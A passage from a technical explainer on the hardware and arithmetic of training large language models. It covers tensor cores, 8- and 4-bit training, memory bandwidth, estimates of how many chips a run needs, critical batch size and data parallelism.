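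A tensor core multiplies small matrices instead of single numbers. The first version, in the V100, multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one cycle. The result has 16 entries, each the sum of four products, which makes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 floating-point operations. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and a clock of 1.53 billion cycles per second, so its peak is 640 × 128 × 1.53 × 10⁹ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

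Tensor cores need fewer transistors for the same arithmetic because they fetch fewer numbers. Doing 64 multiply-adds separately requires reading 192 numbers, three for each. A tensor core reads only 48, the entries of three 4×4 matrices, and uses each entry of the first two matrices four times. It also needs one instruction instead of many.

GPUs group their cores into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each block does 128 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle in the P100 and 512 in the V100. That factor of four accounts for nearly all of the 4.3-fold rise in speed per transistor. Later tensor cores handle larger matrices, and each core does 256 multiply-adds per cycle in the A100 and 512 in the H100.

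Tensor cores speed up only matrix multiplication. Attention also computes an exponential for every pair of tokens it compares, which tensor cores can't do. As matrix arithmetic gets faster, the exponentials take up a larger share of the time. Nvidia therefore quadrupled the rate of 16-bit exponentials per multiprocessor in Rubin, its 2026 generation of chips, relative to the first Blackwell chips.

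### Why fewer bits mean more speed

The P100 is the simplest case. Each of its registers, the small stores that feed the cores, holds 32 bits, enough for one FP32 number or two FP16 numbers. A core processes both FP16 numbers at once. Halving the bits per number also lets the same wires and memory carry twice as many numbers.

Halving the number of bits shrinks the multiplier circuit to about a quarter of its size, because multiplying two n-bit numbers by long multiplication takes about n² small steps. But the chip still has to add up the products in a longer format, usually FP32, to keep rounding errors from building up. Doubling the speed each time the number of bits is halved is therefore a common design choice rather than a law.

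The speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip depends on the format of the numbers as well as their length. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists dense training speeds of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16 bits, 17,500 trillion in FP8 and 35,000 trillion in FP4. Going from 16 bits to FP8 therefore raises the speed 4.4-fold. In 8-bit integers, Rubin does only 250 trillion operations per second, a seventieth of its FP8 speed, although both formats use 8 bits. Nvidia has given most of the silicon to the formats it expects AI developers to use.

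### Can developers train in 8 or 4 bits?

A faster format is only useful if the trained model is about as good. The usual test is to train the same model once in the low-bit format and once in a longer format, then compare the losses. The longer format is usually BF16, a 16-bit format with the same range as FP32 but fewer digits. The loss gap is the extra loss of the low-bit run as a percentage of the loss in the longer format.

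DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that FP8 training works at large scale. Its DeepSeek-V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. DeepSeek first tested the method on a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model trained on 0.9 trillion. In both tests, the loss differed from that of BF16 training by less than 0.25%.

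Four bits are much harder to use because they can represent so few values. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's chips has only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. NVFP4, which Nvidia introduced with Blackwell, makes these values usable by dividing each matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and giving each block its own 8-bit scale. One further scale covers the whole matrix. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale is 2, and the format can represent values such as 12, 8, 6 and 4. A 5 in that block becomes 2.5 after scaling, rounds to 2 or 3, and comes back as 4 or 6. The scales raise the storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

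*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by a team at Nvidia, describes four techniques that keep these errors under control:

- The last layers, and a few other sensitive ones, stay in a longer format. In total this is about 15% of the network.
- Gradients round up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A 2.2 becomes 3 a fifth of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors average out over many steps.
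- Before some multiplications, the chip mixes each group of 16 numbers with a random Hadamard transform, a pattern of additions and subtractions. This spreads out any unusually large number that would otherwise dictate the scale of its block.
- Weights share one scale per 16×16 square, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.

The weights stay in FP32 because a single update is usually far too small to change a 4-bit number. Only the copies used in the multiplications have 4 bits.

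Nvidia's team used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with one trained in 8-bit FP8. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for most of training and widened to slightly above 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding tests, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference the team suspected was partly noise.

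In 2026, Nvidia trained two much larger models mainly in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters (12 billion active) trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active) trained on 20 trillion. A second full run of Ultra in BF16 would have been very expensive, so the team copied the model at three points in training, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The average gap in loss between the copies and the NVFP4 run was below 0.4%. This is good evidence that NVFP4 did little harm, although a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better than copies that had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits.

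Ultra's training also broke down twice. The team traced the first breakdown, at about 8 trillion tokens, to the output layer, where it had begun adding up gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Going back to FP32 solved the problem. The team never found the cause of the second breakdown, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, though it may have done damage earlier in the run. The team went back to the 15-trillion-token point, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) early, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

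Smaller experiments show how much the details matter. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved on the 2025 method and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. When they trained every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training failed after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first.

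Results from short tests warrant caution. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several 4-bit methods on an 8-billion-parameter model after 160 billion tokens. The best was NVFP4 with the model's last four blocks in BF16. The worst used MXFP4, a format with groups of 32 numbers and coarser scales, and adding a Hadamard transform cut its loss gap from 6.53% to 2.11%. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit arithmetic to attention and to the optimizer, which updates the weights, but tests this on only 64 billion tokens.

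| Test | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Format | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 230 billion in total | 0.9 trillion | FP8 | below 0.25% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | below 1%, then above 1.5% (against FP8) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | below 0.4% (against BF16 copies) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | below 1.2% |
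| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | below 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion* | 8 billion | 0.16 trillion | NVFP4, MXFP4 | 0.87 to 6.53% |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 0.064 trillion | FP4 | 0.84% |

Four-bit training works for large models if some layers stay in formats with more bits. By the 6ND rule, Ultra took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/140 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so the published evidence covers only runs much smaller than the largest.

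### How much of the 4-bit speed is left

Making up a small gap in loss takes a much larger percentage increase in compute. OpenAI found in 2020 that loss fell roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute. By that rule, making up a gap of 0.4% takes about 8% more compute, and making up 1% takes about 22% more.

Layers in longer formats take longer to compute. A GB200 runs FP8 twice as fast as BF16, and FP4 four times as fast. If 85% of the arithmetic runs in FP4 and 15% in BF16, the run takes 0.85/4 + 0.15 = 0.36 of the time it would take entirely in BF16. That is 2.8 times as fast as BF16 but only 1.4 times as fast as FP8, while a run entirely in FP4 would be twice as fast as FP8.

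On Rubin, the same mixture would average 1/(0.85/35,000 + 0.15/4,000) = 16,200 trillion FLOP/s, slower than the 17,500 that the chip reaches in FP8 alone. Running the sensitive layers in FP8 instead of BF16 would nearly double the average, to 30,400. Nvidia's 2025 paper recommends either BF16 or 8 bits for these layers. All of these speeds are peaks, and real FP8 runs also keep some work in 16 bits.

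### Memory has not kept up

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs grew 62.3% a year from 2007 to 2025, while their memory bandwidth grew 22.6% a year. The number of 16-bit operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory therefore grew about 32% a year. The P100 can do 29 operations in that time, and the H100 can do 295.

High-bandwidth memory kept the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth from growing wider. The M40 had separate memory chips around the GPU and a connection 384 bits wide. In the P100, Nvidia replaced them with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks the chips, and widened the connection to 4,096 bits. This raised bandwidth 2.5-fold. Further gains need faster signals or more wires between the GPU and its memory. The wires have to leave the GPU near its edges, where there is much less room than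 on the surface that holds the arithmetic units. The B200 has a second die, which added edge as well as area. Its ratio of 16-bit arithmetic to memory bandwidth is 281 operations per byte, slightly below the H100's.

Whether slow memory holds up a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

achieved speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

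Suppose an H100 multiplies two 16-bit matrices with 256 rows and 256 columns. This takes 2 × 256³ = 33.6 million operations, or 34 billionths of a second at peak speed. The chip also has to read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number: 3 × 256² × 2 = 393,000 bytes, which takes 117 billionths of a second. The arithmetic intensity is 85 operations per byte, and the arithmetic units can be busy at most 29% of the time. (Keeping the matrices in the chip's cache between operations would avoid some of the wait.)

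Multiplying two square 16-bit matrices with n rows has an arithmetic intensity of n/3 operations per byte. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to reach its full arithmetic speed, so n must be at least about 890. Shorter number formats require larger matrices because they speed up the arithmetic more than they reduce the memory traffic. With 4-bit inputs and a 16-bit result, a B200 needs n of about 1,700.

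Most matrices in a large model are bigger than that, but some in a mixture of experts can be smaller. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 512 experts in each expert layer and sends each token to 22 of them. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens, each expert receives 352 on average. Multiplying those tokens by one of the expert's 2,048 × 5,120 weight matrices in 4 bits has an arithmetic intensity of about 800, which limits a B200 to 71% of its peak. Developers can avoid this by collecting tokens for the same expert from many chips, though this adds traffic between the chips.

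### The chips of 2026

Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies, 62% more than Blackwell. It is made on TSMC's N3P process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. It is 3.9 times as fast as the B200 in FP8, so speed per transistor rose 2.4-fold, but only 1.8 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the gain comes from the tensor cores, which now add up twice as many products per result in one cycle.

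Some of Rubin's speedup comes from using more power. Nvidia's June datasheet is based on 1,800 watts per chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts the final rating at 2,300 watts. At the higher figure, Rubin does 1.7 times as much FP8 arithmetic per watt as the B200, but less 16-bit arithmetic per watt. In June, Nvidia promised up to 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but its product page listed 19.2 TB/s in October, when the chip was on sale.

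The table compares Rubin with chips from other companies, using the makers' specifications. Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 came out in 2025. AMD presented the MI455X, from its MI400 series, in January 2026.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 4,500 | 180 | 8 | 560 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 288 | 19.2 | 910 |
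| TPU v7 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | 630 |
| Trainium3 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 | 510 |
| MI455X | 20,000 | 432 | 19.6 | 1,020 |

The TPU and Trainium chips are much slower than Rubin and the MI455X, but they have more bandwidth per operation, which makes them easier to keep busy.

Nvidia's most prominent claims for Rubin are about running models, not training them. Nvidia says Rubin will produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, at a tenth of the cost per token. It makes a similar tenfold claim for its eight-GPU Rubin servers, but that figure compares Rubin with sparsity to the B200 without it. The chip's headline speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s also applies to running models with sparsity. Its dense training speed is 35,000 trillion FLOP/s.

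Nvidia projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as B200s. That factor of four is close to the ratio of the two chips' FP4 speeds, 35,000 to 9,000, so only runs that can use the short formats are likely to achieve it. Per dollar, Rubin beats the B200 in FP8 if it costs less than 3.9 times as much, but in 16 bits only if it costs less than 1.8 times as much.

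## How to work out how many chips a training run needs

The number of chips depends on the amount of arithmetic and the time allowed:

chips = training compute / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds).

The 6ND rule gives the training compute. Peak FLOP/s is the maximum speed of one chip in the number format the run will mostly use. Utilization (model FLOP utilization, or MFU) is the share of that peak used for the arithmetic the model requires.

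Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and wants to finish it in 100 days. The chips peak at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the B200's speed in FP8, and utilization is 35%. Each chip then does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 1.58 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so each chip completes 1.36 × 10²² operations. The run therefore needs about 37,000 chips to finish on time, whereas a single chip would take about 10,000 years.

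An H100 running in 16 bits at 38% utilization performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.38 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.25 × 10²¹ operations over the same run, so the run needs about 154,000 of them. The choice of chip and format changes the number of chips needed by a factor of four.

Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong. Utilization has to be measured against the same peak speed that the formula uses. If a developer measures 38% against a chip's 16-bit peak and then multiplies it by the FP8 peak, the formula gives half as many chips as the run needs. The seconds should include only time when the run makes progress that isn't later lost. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) puts that at 80% of the total time for 98,000 GPUs, even with an improved way of recovering from failures. At 80%, the estimate of 37,000 chips rises to 46,000.

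### Memory sets a minimum

A large model also needs many chips because its training data structures do not fit in the memory of one. Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each update. In mixed-precision training, where the multiplications use 16-bit numbers and the updates use 32-bit ones, each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

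- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for an FP32 copy of the weight, which the optimizer updates
- 8 bytes for the two running averages, also in FP32

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on saving memory, counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. A trillion parameters therefore take 16 terabytes, which fills about 60 chips with 270 GB of memory each, or 200 H100s with 80 GB each. In a mixture-of-experts model, all the parameters count toward memory, not just the active ones.

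The 60 chips would have no room left for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the weights, gradients and optimizer data at 24 GB and the activations at about 60 GB, with a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens. Recomputing most of the activations instead of storing them reduced the 60 GB to 8 GB but added 33% to the computation. A program can also fail before the memory is full, because the free space is in scattered pieces. In extreme cases, this happened with more than 30% of the memory still free.

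The minimum number of chips depends on the optimizer. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) explains that Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps only one running average. This saves 4 bytes per parameter and cuts the memory needed for a trillion parameters to 12 terabytes, which fits on 45 chips.

The largest runs need far more chips to finish on time than to fit the model in memory (37,000 versus 60 in this example). Memory still sets the minimum number of chips per replica. If each replica of a trillion-parameter model takes up 60 chips, 37,000 chips hold about 600 replicas, and each needs its own share of every batch.

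### What has driven the growth in compute

The formula also shows that developers can increase training compute by using faster chips, more chips, longer runs or higher utilization. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the first three, using the largest models since 2018.

Logarithms again give each factor's share of the growth. For the number of chips, the share is ln 1.69 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.525/1.294 = 41%.

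| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

The three growth rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI found for training compute. They differ because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilization probably rose too, by about 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had an estimate.

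OpenAI judged in 2018 that the number of chips mattered more than their speed, and this has remained true. The ranges for chip count and chip speed do not overlap, and among the five largest models at each date, chip count's share is even higher, at 48%. Longer runs, which OpenAI did not single out as a cause, have also contributed more than faster chips.

Newer chips cost more, so the growth in chip speed overstates how much cheaper computing contributed. If the chips in these runs followed the 14.8% yearly rise in launch prices that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.41/1.148 = 1.23 a year and accounts for about 16% of the growth in compute. The rest came from spending more on each run, by buying more expensive chips, buying more of them or using them for longer.

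### Why runs longer than about nine months do not pay

Training time cannot keep growing at this rate, because a developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and methods available at the start. A developer who waits can buy faster chips with the same budget and use better algorithms that get more out of each operation, but waiting too long leaves too little time to train.

The best compromise follows from a short calculation. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that lasts L years then has an effective compute proportional to

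L × e^(−gL).

The first factor is the extra computing time from starting earlier, and the second is the loss from using older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, so a given result takes a third as much compute a year later. It also estimates that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

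The 90% confidence interval for the best run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length would be 12 months. By the same formula, runs of 6 and 12 months each reach about 94% of the maximum, so a developer loses little by stopping a few months before the best length or going slightly past it. An 18-month run reaches only 70%, even though it uses twice as much chip time as a nine-month run.

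Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that at that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Not every developer is close to the limit. Microsoft, for example, pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days.

Chip count has grown 1.69-fold a year and training time 1.53-fold. Once training time stops growing, developers will have to increase the number of chips about 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53) to keep compute growing at the same rate. If chip count keeps growing only 1.69-fold a year, compute will grow about 2.4-fold.

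### Why larger batches stop helping

Developers can add chips by adding replicas, but each replica needs data to work on, so more replicas mean a larger batch. Beyond some size, a larger batch barely speeds up learning. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why and gives a way to estimate that size. It describes parallelism as both a major enabler of the growth in compute and a limit on it.

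The chips compute the gradient from a sample of the data, called a batch, so it differs from the gradient over all the data by a random error. With a small batch, the error is large and much of each update is wasted. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the error, which lets the optimizer take longer steps in a better direction. With a very large batch, the gradient is already almost exact, so doubling the batch doubles the work but hardly changes the update.

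McCandlish and colleagues treated the loss near the current parameters as a quadratic function and worked out how much one step lowers it when the step size is the best possible:

ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B),

where B is the batch size, ΔL_max is the improvement from an exact gradient, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the noise scale is

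B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|².

Here G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across individual training examples, summed over all parameters. The more the examples' gradients differ in direction, the more of them the optimizer needs to average.

If the noise scale is 1 million tokens, a batch of 100,000 tokens achieves 9% of the maximum progress per step, and a batch of 200,000 achieves 17%, so doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps. A batch of 10 million achieves 91%, and a batch of 20 million achieves 95%. At that size, doubling the batch doubles the computation per step for almost no benefit.

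Over a full run, this leads to a trade-off between data and time. If D_min is the smallest amount of data that can reach a given loss and S_min the smallest number of steps, then

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit) and S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B),

where B_crit = D_min / S_min is the critical batch size. At B_crit, a run takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from classifying images to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within a factor of ten, and it rose during training as the loss fell. The largest useful batch was tens of thousands of images for image classification and millions of game moments for Dota 2, which helps explain why some applications could use so many more chips than others.

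### Measurements on language models

The 2018 theory assumes a simpler optimizer than Adam, and its short formula for the noise scale assumes equal curvature in every direction. Neither assumption holds for language models, so later researchers measured the critical batch size by training models with different batch sizes.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch as the one at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with a small batch. (In the 2018 trade-off, that is a fifth of B_crit.) When they enlarged the model but kept the amount of data fixed, the critical batch hardly changed. When they trained a 302-million-parameter model on more data, it grew according to

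B* = 22.91 × D^0.47,

with both quantities in tokens. Four times as much data therefore allows about twice the batch.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same exponent at Cerebras, a chip company, using different data, a different model design and the 2018 definition. This makes the square-root pattern fairly credible, at least for models of a few billion parameters or fewer. The pattern also gives developers in a hurry a reason to train a smaller model on more data, since more data allows a larger batch. In one comparison with large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 training tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on time and compute.

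In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how the critical batch changes during training. They took saved copies of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models from different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. It began near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated the critical batch by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not a way to calculate the limit on batch size.

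Because the critical batch is smallest at the start, a run can begin with a small batch and enlarge it later. Merrill and colleagues did this with the 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch twice and multiplying the learning rate by √2 each time. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original in 43% fewer steps.

The measurements differ for very long runs. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a batch size of 17 million tokens for a run of 3 trillion tokens and keeps rising for longer runs, while the OLMo measurements suggest a plateau. Merrill and colleagues said it was unclear whether the growth they saw fit the square-root rule.

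The limit is also gradual. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of 10.4 billion tokens, and the formula gives a critical batch of 1.2 million tokens for runs of that length. The best loss changed by only 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. Developers who want a safety margin can use the method described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which is to subtract 20% from the formula's result and round down to a power of two.

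A better optimizer raises the limit on batch size. Adam scales the update to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. Khona and colleagues at Nvidia compared the two on mixture-of-experts models, starting from a batch of 25 million tokens. Adam's results worsened with larger batches, while Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, remained stable and efficient up to 100 million tokens. A model with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active), trained on a trillion tokens, reached a lower loss with Muon at 50 million tokens per batch than with Adam at 25 million.

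Larger batches still lowered scores in some of these tests. A smaller model trained with Muon scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro with a batch of 25 million tokens and 55.6% with 75 million. Adam, however, scored only 54.5% with 25 million. The largest experiments used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute for the run planned above.

Mixture-of-experts models may tolerate large batches partly because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In the 72-billion-parameter model, each token goes to 6 of 512 experts, so a batch of 50 million tokens gives each expert about 590,000. The layers that all tokens share still process the full batch, and they set the limit on batch size.

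### How batch size caps the number of replicas

Suppose the planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active. By the 6ND rule, the run uses 83 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula then gives a critical batch of 22.91 × (8.3 × 10¹³)^0.47, or about 80 million tokens.

Each replica uses 60 chips. Suppose it must process at least 16 texts of 8,192 tokens in every step, or about 131,000 tokens, to keep those chips busy. The batch of 80 million tokens can then supply 80 million / 131,000 = 610 replicas, or 36,600 chips. That is almost exactly the number needed to finish in 100 days.

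To finish sooner, the developer could add replicas and enlarge the batch beyond 80 million tokens, but the run would then need more data and more computation. The next table applies the 2018 trade-off to this run. The critical batch of 80 million tokens is a fifth of the B_crit in that trade-off, so B_crit is 400 million tokens.

| Chips | Batch (million tokens) | Data (trillion tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
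|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | 80 | 83 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100 |
| 73,000 | 160 | 97 | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 58 |
| 180,000 | 400 | 139 | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 33 |
| 370,000 | 800 | 208 | 12.5 × 10²⁶ | 25 |

With ten times as many chips, the run is only four times as fast and uses 2.5 times as much compute. The run takes at least about 17 days however many replicas the developer adds, because it needs a minimum number of steps and adding replicas doesn't shorten each step.

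These figures extrapolate the formula to more than 3,000 times the data used in the experiments behind it. If the critical batch instead levels off at 17 million tokens, as it did for OLMo, the run can use only 128 replicas, or 7,700 chips, and would take about 480 days. If Muon allows a critical batch of 100 million tokens, the limit is about 760 replicas, or 46,000 chips. A developer planning a run of this size would need to measure the critical batch on smaller models with the same optimizer and data, then check it again during the run using saved copies of the model.

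The cap limits the number of replicas, so a developer can also use more chips by dividing each replica among more of them. This shortens each step without changing the batch size. Salpekar and colleagues chose 10 to 20 replicas for their tests on 98,000 GPUs, with roughly 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs in each. That is far more than memory alone would require, although the GPUs within each of these replicas also split some of the batch.

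### How many chips recent runs have used

The formula uses only the chip count for one training run, but published counts may refer to a short test or a whole site.

Google trained a system on 800 GPUs in 2016, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, according to *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* (Rahman, 2024). Google used even more chips for Gemini Ultra but did not publish precise details. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. They give a range of 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs for the models that followed Llama 3, but no figure for each model.

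The best-documented larger run is GPT-6 Astra's. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company pre-trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data center in Texas, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). It was OpenAI's first run of that size.

| Run or site | Chips | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
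| Google's NASv3, 2016 | 800 GPUs | One run |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | One run |
| Meta, published January 2026 | About 32,000 GPUs | A recurring training job |
| Meta, published January 2026 | 98,000 GPUs | A test of recovery from failures |
| MAI-Base-2, 2026 | 16,000 GB200s | Pre-training, 38 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | More than 100,000 GPUs | Pre-training |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | A whole site |

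From 2016 to 2026, the largest documented number of chips in a training run rose from 800 to 100,000, or about 1.6-fold a year. That is close to the 1.69-fold a year that Epoch AI found with a different method. Chip counts alone are a poor measure of a run's size. Microsoft used about as many chips for MAI-Base-2 as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, but each of Microsoft's GB200s is about 2.5 times as fast as one of Meta's H100s at 8-bit arithmetic.

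The formula also helps check whether a reported chip count is plausible. If GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 chips ran at 35% of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the run lasted about 69 days. At the B200's 16-bit speed, it would have lasted about 138 days. Both are reasonable lengths for a training run, so the compute estimate and the chip count are consistent.

Site capacity is much larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists computing power equivalent to nearly 1.5 million H100s at that site, which SpaceXAI owns and shares with Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection. By the formula, the whole site could complete the planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. But the minimum in the batch-size example is 17 days, so a developer with the entire site could not finish the run in ten days just by adding replicas.

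## How to divide a model and its data among chips

A developer can give each chip different training data, different layers, a slice of every layer, different experts or a different part of a long text. Large runs combine several of these divisions. Each division reduces the memory or arithmetic needed per chip, but the chips must then exchange data that a single chip would already have. The exchanges differ greatly in size and frequency, so a good layout can more than double the speed of a run.

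### Collective operations

In a collective operation, all the chips in a group exchange data. Suppose chip 1 holds the numbers (1, 2) and chip 2 holds (3, 4).

| Operation | Effect | Chip 1 ends with | Chip 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-gather | Every chip gets all the pieces | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 4) |
| Reduce-scatter | The chips add their lists, and each gets one part of the sum | 4 | 6 |
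| All-reduce | The chips add their lists, and each gets the whole sum | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| All-to-all | Each chip sends a different piece to every other chip | (1, 3) | (2, 4) |

Let S be the size in bytes of the list that each chip ends with in an all-gather, or starts with in a reduce-scatter, all-to-all or all-reduce. In a group of n chips, each chip sends about S × (n − 1)/n bytes in an efficient all-gather, reduce-scatter or all-to-all. It sends twice that in an efficient all-reduce, which is equivalent to a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. In a large group these amounts are close to S and 2S, so adding more chips barely increases the traffic per chip.

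### Data parallelism

Data parallelism gives every chip a copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The chips exchange data only once per step, in an all-reduce of the gradients. For a model with 4 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, the gradient size S is 8 GB, so each chip sends about 16 GB per step, whether there are a hundred replicas or a thousand.

Most of this exchange can happen during the backward pass, because the chips can add up the last layer's gradients while they compute those of earlier layers. An exchange is called "exposed" if the chips have to wait for it because no other work is ready.

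Memory limits this method first. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The critical batch size then limits the number of replicas.

### Sharded data parallelism

Plain data parallelism stores identical weights, gradients and optimizer data on every chip. Microsoft's ZeRO method divides them among the chips in three stages. The table assumes 64 chips, the Adam optimizer, 16-bit gradients and one exchange of gradients per step.

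| Method | What each chip stores | Bytes stored per parameter | Bytes sent per parameter per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Everything | 16 | 4 |
| ZeRO-1 | All weights and gradients, 1/64 of the optimizer data | 4.2 | 4 |
| ZeRO-2 | All weights, 1/64 of the rest | 2.2 | 4 |
| ZeRO-3 | 1/64 of everything | 0.25 | 6 |

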